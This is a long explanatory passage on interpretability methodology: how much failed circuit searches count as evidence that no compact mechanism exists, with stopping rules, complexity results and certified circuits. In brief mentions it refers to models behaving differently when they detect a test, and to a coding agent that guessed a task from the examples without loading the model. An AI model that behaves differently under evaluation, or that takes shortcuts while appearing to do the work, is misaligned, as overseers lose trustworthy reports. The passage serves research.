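The detection criteria were fixed in advance, and the full procedure met all of them in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared most of their connections, with an average overlap of 0.79 out of 1. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The researchers also tested the connections specific to one condition on the other conditions, and divided the benefit there by the benefit on the original condition. This ratio was −0.06 between the two rules, meaning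 the connections gave no benefit, whereas it had been at least 0.81 between word frequencies.

This is good evidence that the tests can detect a clean separation. But six successes out of six still allow a miss rate of up to 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and a failed search with that miss rate would lower a prior of 0.7 only to 0.48. The six models were also probably among the easier cases, because each had already shown a clear separation when the researchers ablated whole groups of components. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note that the control doesn't establish that the procedure would detect naturally arising competing mechanisms in pretrained models, and that it doesn't test whether the search recovers particular planted connections.

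They also estimated the power of their main test, which made 15 comparisons per model between a circuit's accuracy on its own kind of prompt and the accuracy of other circuits on the same prompts. The smallest advantage the test could detect with 80 per cent power ranged from 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model, or about three to six of the 225 test prompts per condition. The test could easily have missed a smaller advantage. The researchers call these figures nominal because the calculation treats the 15 comparisons as independent, although they share circuits and come from only three rounds of sampling.

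The test found a small advantage, 0.016 to 0.029 points, in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, which took replacement values from other prompts, because the advantage disappeared when they used zeros instead. But zeroing also reduced the three largest models' accuracy to near chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

With mean values as replacements, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest models it was two to four times as big as in the original test. In the billion-parameter model, for example, it was about 0.07 points instead of 0.03. If the smaller difference was significant and the larger one was not, the second measurement was probably noisier. Altman and Bland's warning therefore applies here, and this part of the case against separate mechanisms is weaker than the positive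 control.

### Why planted mechanisms may be easier to find

A high score on planted mechanisms shows that a search can find mechanisms like those, but natural ones may be harder to find. When a planted mechanism is compiled from a program, the programmer has chosen steps that people understand, and the compiler keeps the variables separate. Models with planted mechanisms tend to be small, so there are fewer wrong candidates. Researchers may also tune a search on cases where they know the answer, which they can't do on a real model. Bayat Makou and colleagues report a general concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers.

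*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tries to narrow this gap with a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories in ordinary English. At each token, every MLP layer keeps only the eight strongest of its 8,192 neurons and sets the rest to zero, so the layer's output is always the sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given only a description of what activates a neuron, another language model could tell active from inactive examples 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

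Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether two standard methods would recover the known vectors of one layer. They gave both methods the right dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a natural model. For each true vector, they found the closest vector the method had learned and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.71 for transcoders, which imitate the layer's computation, and 0.47 for sparse autoencoders, which only rebuild its output. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24.

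Even with these advantages, the sparse autoencoder's features were often a poor match for the units the model used. If researchers found no small circuit among those features, a small circuit of neurons could easily still exist. The problem may be worse in ordinary models. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron blended about 150 of the original neurons.

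The researchers also searched for circuits in the sparse model itself. For 14 of 15 further prompts, they found a set of at most 50 neurons that reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability the model gave to its next word. The median size was 12 neurons. The failure on the remaining prompt doesn't show whether the search missed such a set or none exists, because knowing a model's units doesn't reveal which of them a given prediction needs.

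Natural mechanisms could be easier to find than those in benchmarks, because a trained model may contain many adequate circuits for a behaviour. A search would then have to find only one of them to refute a claim of absence, whereas a benchmark usually has only one right answer. Nobody has measured how far this offsets the difficulties.

### Structure in random networks

Positive controls measure s but not f. To estimate f, researchers need models with nothing to find, and they usually use networks with random weights.

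*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Some locations appeared to respond by chance because the analysis tested a very large number of them without correcting for the number of tests.

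Many interpretability methods have given plausible-looking results on networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues list studies where maps of the important parts of an image still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the network's weights, and where sparse autoencoders produced seemingly interpretable features from untrained transformers. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have produced several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the weights were random.

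A high false-positive rate weakens the evidence from a method's failures as well as from its successes. Suppose a method has s = 0.9 and f = 0.8, and the prior probability that a mechanism exists is 0.7. A reported find raises that probability only to 0.72. A failure lowers it to 0.54, the same as a failure by a method that misses half of all mechanisms but never reports a false one. A researcher who knew that the method finds nine mechanisms out of ten, but ignored its false positives, would have lowered the probability to 0.19.

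Méloux and colleagues propose a direct test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and score each result in the same way, for example by a circuit's faithfulness. The P value is then

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

They tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018, with probes trained to read sentiment from the model's activations on film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. When they repeated the test with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, but by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

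A random network still preserves much of the information about the words it receives, and a probe can use this. The sentiment result therefore undermines the idea that accurate probes reveal something BERT learned in training, but it doesn't establish that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible P value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 0.05 threshold only if it outperforms all 20. BERT's advantage over the random networks also grew in the later layers, which suggests that a larger test might have detected it.

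An absence claim is about a trained model that performs a behaviour without a compact mechanism. Random networks usually can't perform the behaviour at all, so their false-positive rate could differ from that of such a model. To measure the trained model's rate, researchers would need a network they knew to work through many small contributions, which is hard to establish without first proving an absence claim. Méloux and colleagues regard passing the random-network test as a very low bar.

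### Disagreement about the starting point

Even someone who knew s and f exactly would still have to choose p, and researchers disagree about it. Some expect that most of what a neural network does will be simple enough for people to understand. They point out that many people once expected both living cells and neural networks to be hopelessly messy. Researchers who looked closely found a lot of fairly simple structure in both, though often not the structure they had guessed.

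Others who have studied the same kinds of model say this doesn't match their experience. They think the early successes mean that networks are probably neither wholly opaque nor easy to understand, but give little guidance on anything in between. Opinions on that middle range depend largely on intuition or on evidence from other fields. The sceptics also suggest making the question measurable by asking how long a manual people would need to account for a given share of a model's performance.

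The table gives the probability that a mechanism exists after one failed search, for four starting probabilities. It assumes that the search never produces false finds. The last column gives the sensitivity the search would need for a failure to lower the probability to 0.05.

| Prior p | After failure, s = 0.5 | After failure, s = 0.9 | After failure, s = 0.98 | Sensitivity needed for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
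| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.99 |

Suppose a search with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds no compact mechanism. A sceptic who initially gave such a mechanism a probability of 0.3 can reasonably treat the question as closed, while an optimist who started at 0.9 can reasonably still regard it as almost even. They can agree on how strong the evidence is if the researchers report how many positive controls they ran, how many succeeded and what the method found in random networks. Without those figures, they can keep disagreeing about whether the search missed a mechanism or the model has none.

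The record of successes is also a poor guide to p, because researchers didn't choose their tasks at random. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the tasks in this field have been deliberately simple, and the Mary-and-John task is typical. Even if the success rate on such tasks is high, the rate across everything a model does could be much lower. A better estimate would come from searching for mechanisms behind a random sample of behaviours, using a method of known sensitivity, and counting failures as carefully as successes.

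## When to stop searching

After a failed search, a team must decide whether to stop searching and whether to assert that no compact mechanism exists. The first decision depends on how much time and computing more work would take, how useful a find would be and what else the team could be doing, while the second depends on the evidence. A team that loses its computing budget has a good reason to stop but has learned nothing about the model. Conversely, a team with strong evidence of absence may reasonably run one more search if it takes little effort and someone intends to rely on the conclusion. Most stopping rules help only with deciding whether to stop.

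### Fixed budgets and diminishing returns

The simplest rule is a limit on time, computing power or attempts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, a language model agent that can write and run experiments. Given a circuit, HyVE proposes a role for each component and tests it by ablation or patching. It gets three rounds of hypotheses per component. If none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on.

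A search can run out of budget because of its own faults. When HyVE ran on GPT-5.4, it designed the soundest tests in a sample the researchers scored by hand. But only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, and it left more components unresolved than it did with either of the other two proprietary models. The circuits came from small transformers with known mechanisms, so every unresolved component had a role to find.

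Another rule is to stop when further effort no longer improves the result. Khadka automated a version of this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The trained program, called a policy, removes connections from GPT-2 small. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut all connections out of one component, or stop. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls steeply if faithfulness drops below a target. Stopping gives a reward of zero, so the best policy stops once any further cuts would reduce its total reward.

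This rule has a weakness, which is that the search method may cause the plateau, not the model. One of Khadka's tasks was to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is". The target score was 0.9, on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is a perfect match with the model's predictions. ACDC, the algorithm that tests connections one at a time, scored at most 0.72 across three thresholds. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that GPT-2 small has no compact circuit for capitals. After some extra training on the task, Khadka's policy reached 0.89 with 650 of the model's 32,000 connections.

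Circuit size also depends on the starting point. Khadka also trained policies from scratch on single tasks. After 200 rounds, their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those of the policy that had trained on other tasks first and then for only 80 rounds on the new one.

### Bayesian search theory

Bayesian search theory uses each failure to decide where to look next. The US Navy developed it in the Second World War to find German submarines. Gurley and Stone (2016) list later successes, including the searches for the submarine USS Scorpion and for Air France Flight 447. The searcher divides the area into places and estimates, for each one, the probability that the object is there and the probability that a search would detect it. The next search goes to the place with the highest value of

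(probability that the object is there × probability of detecting it there) / cost.

After each failed search, the probability that the object is in the place just searched falls, and the probabilities for all the other places rise. Assaf and Zamir (1985), in *Optimal Sequential Search*, prove that for a single object, it is still optimal to search the most promising place at each stage when the initial probabilities are uncertain. When there are several objects and finding any one is enough, the best strategy can be very different. This complicates circuit research, because a model may contain several adequate circuits.

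Suppose there is a 0.45 probability that a behaviour has a compact circuit of attention heads, a 0.25 probability that it has one only in learned features, and a 0.3 probability that it has neither. Each search of the heads takes one week, each search of the features takes two, and a search in the right units succeeds half the time. At first, the chance of success per week is 22.5 per cent for heads and 6.25 per cent for features. After two failed searches of the heads, it is 8.5 per cent for heads and 9.4 per cent for features, so the researcher should switch to features even though each search takes twice as long.

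Whether to run that search depends on the value of finding a mechanism. If finding one is worth ten weeks of work, the search returns about 0.94 weeks of value for each week spent, and later searches would not make up the loss. In that case the researcher should stop, even though the probability that a mechanism exists is still 0.55.

In economist Martin Weitzman's 1979 model, a searcher opens boxes that each have a cost and an uncertain prize, and stops when the best prize so far makes no closed box worth opening. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) points out that opening one of these boxes reveals nothing about the others. When results do carry over, the searcher can become more optimistic about the remaining options, and the optimal search may never end. Optimism rises mildly in the circuit example, where two failures with heads raise the probability of a circuit of features from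 0.25 to 0.38.

Researchers rarely know how good their search is, so the detection probabilities are uncertain too. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, worked out when to stop if the searcher is unsure both that the object exists and that the sensor works well. Their basic rule is to continue as long as

P(object exists, given no find so far) × expected detection rate × value of the object > cost per unit of time.

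A long failed search is evidence both that the object is absent and that the sensor is weak, because either would explain the failure. To separate the two explanations, Tatsuno and Kisi scatter dummies that give the same signal as the real object. The searcher counts each dummy they find and puts it back at a random location. The more dummies the searcher has found, the earlier the deadline for giving up on the real object.

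In one of their examples, the object has a 0.5 probability of existing, and the search must find it 99.9 per cent of the time if it does. Dummies cut the expected search time from 13.26 units to 4.27. When the required success rate was 87 per cent, dummies cut the time only from 1.22 units to 1.16. Dummies are positive controls that run during the search instead of before it. An interpretability team could plant dummies by training known mechanisms into a copy of the model, although these may be easier to find than natural ones.

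### Sequential tests and equivalence tests

A sequential test gives a rule for both when to stop searching and what to conclude. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the researcher first chooses two acceptable error rates. After each search, they calculate the probability of all the results so far if no mechanism exists, then divide it by the probability of the same results if one does. With both error rates at 5 per cent, the researcher accepts that no mechanism exists if this ratio reaches 19, accepts that one does if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps searching.

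Suppose each search reports a mechanism half the time if there is one, and a fifth of the time if there is none. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so seven failures in a row are enough to accept absence. Each reported find multiplies it by 0.4, so four in a row are enough to accept existence. The starting probability still matters, because at a ratio of 19, a researcher who began at 0.7 would still give the mechanism a probability of 0.11. Multiplying the ratios this way is also valid only if the searches fail independently, which is often false if they use the same units.

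An equivalence test lets a researcher claim that an effect is smaller than a stated margin, rather than just "not significant". The researcher sets the margin before seeing the confidence interval for the effect, because setting it afterwards would let them choose the verdict. They accept equivalence only if the whole interval, usually at 90 per cent, lies within the margin. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1 per cent, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5 per cent. The head's effect is negligible if the margin is 3 per cent, but the test is inconclusive if the margin is 2 per cent.

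Equivalence tests work well for claims about a particular effect, but an absence claim covers every explanation within its limits. The tests can also miss important heads when backup heads compensate for their removal. Knocking out the heads that copy the answer in the Mary-and-John task lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent for this reason, so a test with a 10 per cent margin could have classed those heads as negligible.

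| Rule | What it needs | What it gives | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A limit on time, compute or attempts | A time to stop | A broken search and a thorough one end alike |
| Diminishing returns | Recent gains for the effort spent | A plateau | Another method may get past the plateau |
| Bayesian search | Probabilities and costs for each place, and the value of a find | The next place to search, or a reason to give up | The list may omit the right place |
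| Sequential test | Error rates, sensitivity and false-positive rate | Absence, existence or a reason to continue | Searches with a common weakness count as independent |
| Equivalence test | A margin and a measured effect | An effect below the margin, or no verdict | The result doesn't extend to explanations nobody tested |

### The dispute over optional stopping

Researchers often look at their results as they go and use them to decide whether to continue. Statisticians disagree about whether this changes what the results mean.

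The same results can pass or fail a significance test depending on when the researcher planned to stop. Suppose a hypothesis about a circuit predicts which of two answers a model will give after an ablation, and it is right on nine prompts and wrong on three. If the researcher planned to use 12 prompts, the probability of doing at least this well by guessing is 0.073, which misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the researcher planned to continue until the third wrong prediction, the probability is 0.033, which meets the threshold.

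According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in a result depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes that result. If the circuit hypothesis predicts correctly with probability θ, the probability of the result is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under both plans, so the choice of plan doesn't affect the evidence. Defenders of the principle think it absurd that the evidence should depend on what the researcher would have done if the outcomes had been different.

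The plan for when to stop matters to frequentists because they judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly. When no effect exists, a researcher who tests for significance at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will report an effect about 14 per cent of the time instead of 5. A researcher who keeps testing with unlimited data is certain to get a significant result eventually.

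Defenders of the likelihood principle reply that this is a defect of P values. If the researcher states two exact hypotheses in advance and one of them is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio will ever favour the false one by a factor of 19 is at most 1/19, whatever the stopping rule. This bound no longer holds if the researcher chooses the rival hypothesis after seeing the data.

The dispute matters less for absence claims than for P values, because both sides need a full record of the searches. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle can calculate the weight of ten failures from the searches' sensitivity and false-positive rate, without knowing why the researcher stopped at ten. But if each search of a model with no mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of a false find, ten independent searches will produce at least one 65 per cent of the time. If the researcher stops at the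 first find and leaves out the earlier failures, neither side can assess the result properly.

### Searches with a shared blind spot

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that if a search plan always makes the best use of the searcher's own probabilities, its true probability of detecting a stationary object approaches 1 as the search continues. However, the plan will never search a place to which the searcher assigns zero probability. Circuit researchers can exclude the mechanism they are looking for in the same way through their choice of units.

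Suppose the prior probability that a mechanism exists is 0.7, and each search finds half of the mechanisms that its units can express. If the mechanism exists, there is a 20 per cent chance that the units cannot express it. The probability that n searches all miss an existing mechanism is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ. The table uses this probability in the formula for a failed search and compares the result with the case where the units can express everything.

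| Failed searches | P(exists), no blind spot | P(exists), shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.32 |

After five failures, a sixth failure in the same units lowers the probability only from 0.34 to 0.33. If the sixth search uses other units, with the same success rate and an unrelated blind spot of the same size, its failure lowers the probability to 0.24. Three failures in each set of units would have lowered it to 0.17. Varying the method therefore lowers the probability more than repeating it does, unless both methods miss the same mechanisms.

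Khadka's search can miss faithful circuits. The policy can't choose among all 32,000 connections, so a ranking based on gradients first discards all but 3,000. For induction, in which a model continues a sequence that it has seen earlier in the text, the list of candidates had to grow to about 16,000 connections before it contained a faithful circuit. No number of searches among the top 3,000 would have found one, and Khadka left induction out of the study.

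Khadka also built circuits directly from this ranking, scoring the connections with two different measures. With one measure, the circuits reached 0.9 on completing Python documentation but not on capitals. With the other, the results were reversed. A researcher who kept using only one measure would have kept failing on the same task, while one who tried both would have succeeded on both tasks.

### The DeepMind team's rules and the replies

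In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It cited disappointing progress and the arrival of models with more interesting behaviour to study. The team now starts from a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they detect a test. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal.

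Researchers can also begin from curiosity, but with a time limit. They aim for two weeks and check every few days whether they have found anything interesting. At the end, they look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have learned. Predicting that some intervention will change the model's behaviour is enough. If they can't find a suitable task, they should move on. They may extend the period once, with a new limit.

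The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows why it wanted such rules. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. This revealed little about whether the autoencoders would ever make models understandable, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. After poor results on several practical tasks, the team gave this research a lower priority because the benefits didn't justify so much investment, "not because we thought the technique was useless".

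The post also says that its authors "can't rule out" success at full reverse-engineering with more time and money. They decided where to put their effort without claiming that there was nothing to find. The post suggests that after two unsuccessful weeks, researchers can try another approach to the same problem.

Some readers thought that rules like these would end the wrong projects. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially not within ten years. The post accepts that undirected work might produce the most important insights, and says the team disagrees about how much of it to support. A later critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that proxy tasks make interpretability compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't look inside the model. Projects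 then survive if they beat those methods, whether or not they produced any understanding. On this view, a team could abandon a search that was getting closer to a mechanism because simple prompting did better on the task.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the original aim. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. Each attention head in the published Mary-and-John circuit has 64 channels. Gao's group can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons in total, but it does so in new models that it trained to have simple circuits. This is evidence that a network can perform such behaviours compactly, but not that existing models do. Gao expects the techniques to extend to existing models.

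Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress. Every technique currently scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually tighten them. This works for ranking techniques, but researchers can't tell from a score of zero whether full understanding is far off or impossible. Gao concedes that it may be impossible but thinks it is worth pursuing because success would be so valuable. Gao and the DeepMind team therefore disagree less about the evidence than about how valuable success would be and what the next researcher should work on.

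The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, responded to the debate by releasing a collection of very small models. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model but did not fully understand it, and published it as a challenge so others can continue the search.

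### Cheaper searches and old decisions

One commenter on Gao's post suggested that a line of research is promising if it could succeed after ten years with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now. Such help would affect many decisions to stop, because they depend on how much work a search takes. In the example with heads and features, the researcher stopped because another search would return only 0.94 weeks of value per week of work. If automation halves the work, the return rises to 1.89, and the researcher should resume. The probability that a mechanism exists is still 0.55, since nobody has learned anything new about the model.

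Khadka's policy was an attempt to make searches reusable. Without further training, it found circuits for seven behaviours it had never seen, scoring 0.83 on a simple syllogism and almost 1 on gendered pronouns. Training it took about 600,000 runs of GPT-2 small. Each later search took about 2,500 runs, while ACDC averaged about 8,300 across the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. At those rates, the policy would need fewer total runs than ACDC only after roughly 100 behaviours. However, ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours. The policy also needed extra training to find its best circuits on new behaviours, which took about 40,000 runs each time, more than ACDC needed. Khadka does not claim that the policy saves computing power overall.

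Language-model agents reduce the human labour of the search. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out their roles. The agent ran experiments until it was ready to state a final hypothesis, averaging 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations were competitive with those of human experts, but a single-pass system that chose no experiments of its own did about as well. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published answers.

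Agents have since taken on more of the search. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system that looks for features as well as explaining them. For *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), a study of circuit discovery, AI coding agents debugged the code and ran the large batches of experiments, and the researchers approved each run.

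A cheaper search isn't necessarily more sensitive. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 circuits. When Claude Code could choose its own procedure, it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that current tools for examining a model's internals give interpretability agents no clear advantage. Falling costs can therefore justify reopening a search before there is any reason to treat its failure as stronger evidence of absence. If a thousand more searches with the blind spot in the example above found nothing, the probability that a mechanism exists would still be about 0.32.

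## What can be proved about the smallest mechanism

Repeated failures to find a compact mechanism can make it likely that none exists, but they never prove it. A proof is possible in principle once the units, size limit, inputs and permitted error are fixed, because the model then has a finite number of candidate circuits that researchers could test one by one.

### Testing every candidate

Each extra connection in a circuit doubles the number of subsets to test. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, points out that a circuit of 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, while one of 400 has 2⁴⁰⁰, a number with 121 digits. Kumar tested every subset of 19 small circuits. This kind of test can prove that nothing smaller inside the circuit works, but a smaller circuit may still exist among the connections the search had already discarded.

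A low size limit makes an exhaustive search more manageable. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 500 million sets of up to five heads. At a thousand sets per second, a computer could test them all in six days. Testing all sets of up to ten heads would take about 26,000 years, and the published Mary-and-John circuit has 26 heads. Even for tiny networks trained to imitate logic gates, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) covers only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the components, because the full list was unmanageable.

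The answer also depends on which inputs the test covers. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies the related problem of how many of its inputs a fixed system can do without. In one example, a digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction, but over all 4¹⁶ possible images (about 4.3 billion), the classifier needs 15. The classifier is a decision tree, so its branches divide the images into regions with one prediction each. Simas could therefore prove the result by comparing regions instead of running every image, but a transformer has no ready-made list of such regions.

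### How hard the problem is in general

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid testing every candidate mechanism. It studies multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a "yes" answer, given the right evidence. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm solves them.

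The central problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the same output as the full network. For a single input, this is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed circuit is easy to check. The problem is harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit is hard.

| Problem | One input | All inputs |
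|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Harder than NP, on standard assumptions |
| Can ablating at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k neurons include one from every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a faithful circuit and one neuron it can't lose | Efficient | Open |

Restricting the problem doesn't help much. Finding a small faithful circuit stays hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and the circuit itself is small. More precisely, no algorithm is likely to confine the explosive growth in running time to those quantities. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, on standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses,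 however small.

These results make a circuit's absence harder to establish than its existence. A researcher who finds a circuit can convince others by running it on the input. In general, no evidence of absence can be checked efficiently unless NP, the class of problems in which a "yes" is easy to check, equals coNP, the class in which a "no" is easy to check. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ.

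The last problem in the table is easy because the circuit only has to contain one neuron whose removal breaks it, and the rest may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which runs efficiently, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find minimal ones. So if ACDC stops at 300 connections, that is weak evidence that the smallest circuit is close to that size.

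However, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy for a particular network. The proofs use specially constructed networks, and training may produce easier ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also note that researchers can translate the single-input problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software often solves well in practice. Their proofs for faithful circuits require the circuit to match the network's output exactly, and they leave open how much allowing some error would help.

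Computational hardness is a reason to expect that general search methods will miss some of the compact mechanisms that exist, so a failed search is weaker evidence of absence. The hardness itself does not suggest that a model has no compact mechanism.

### When pruning stops too early

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example that defeats one-at-a-time pruning. The network has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

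- v₁ computes x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.
- v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two equal pairs cancel and v₆ adds nothing, so the output is always x₂, which node v₁ could produce alone.

Suppose a researcher removes a node whenever the remaining ones still give the right output for every input. Only v₆ can be removed, because everything left cancels to 0 without v₁, and removing one member of a pair leaves its partner uncancelled. Pruning in any order therefore stops at five nodes, although one is enough. If the network had been built without v₆, pruning would have returned the whole network. An exhaustive search would find v₁ by testing only 64 subsets, 16 of which give the right output.

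Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, each stricter than the one before.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

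Claiming absence requires the strictest grade of proof, because it means that no adequate circuit is smaller than the limit. Pruning can at best show that the procedure failed to shrink one particular circuit.

The same procedure reliably identifies unnecessary inputs when a system must handle every combination of input values. Simas proves that, in this case, the individually necessary inputs always form the unique smallest adequate set, so testing each input separately is enough to find it. This guarantee does not extend to internal components, because they can cancel or replace one another.

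Pruning fails in the example because adding a node can break a faithful circuit. Node v₁ is faithful alone, but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Similarly, the 13-head version of the Mary-and-John circuit was more faithful than the full one. Hadad and colleagues prove that if a faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts never turns a pass into a fail, one-at-a-time pruning always reaches a subset-minimal circuit, though it may not be the smallest one.

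### Certified circuits and lower bounds

To get a monotonic test, Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to agree with the model, within a set tolerance, over a whole region of inputs and not just on samples. The agreement must also survive any values that the rest of the network could take over a region at least as large. (A further technical condition concerns which combinations of values are possible.)

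They check this with a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output. They join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, circuits checked only on samples averaged 16.5 convolutional filters, and fewer than half of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. Certified circuits all did, and averaged 19.2 filters, but each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for a circuit checked only on samples.

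The method can also prove that no faithful circuit exists below a certain size. Suppose the network fails a monotonic test, one where adding components never turns a pass into a fail, when filters 3 and 7 are both removed. Any circuit that lacks both filters must also fail, so every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. Hadad and colleagues call such a group a blocking set. After collecting many blocking sets, they compute the size of the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each. No faithful circuit can have fewer components than that.

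In some of their runs, a pruned circuit was the same size as the lower bound, which proves that it was the smallest possible. An absence claim needs this kind of proof, which covers every circuit in the chosen units without testing each one. However, the proof depends on the test being monotonic. In the six-node example, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the network, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that every faithful circuit has at least five nodes.

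Each proof holds for one network, one choice of units, and small regions around particular images. The networks were small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Counting descriptions

For some behaviours, a counting argument can rule out short explanations in any units, including units that nobody has invented. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 arbitrary pairs, each linking a made-up name to a digit, and every digit was equally likely. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of answers. To single one out takes

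log₂(10¹⁰⁰⁰) = 1,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3,322 bits.

A few tables have shorter descriptions, such as the one in which every answer is 7, but there are too few descriptions of 3,300 bits or fewer to cover even one table in a million. Any explanation that yields all 1,000 answers, whatever units it uses, is also a description of the table, so it almost certainly needs more than 3,300 bits.

If the explanation may get 100 of the 1,000 answers wrong, the requirement falls to about 2,536 bits, because one description can then cover many similar tables. The argument also requires that the pairs be arbitrary. If a hidden rule produced them, a short explanation might state the rule.

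A long description also does not imply a large circuit. About 208 weights of 16 bits each could hold 3,322 bits, so the circuit might be small measured in heads or neurons. The procedure may be simple too, since "look up the name in the table" is a short instruction even when the table is long. A language model's recall of unrelated facts could work partly this way.

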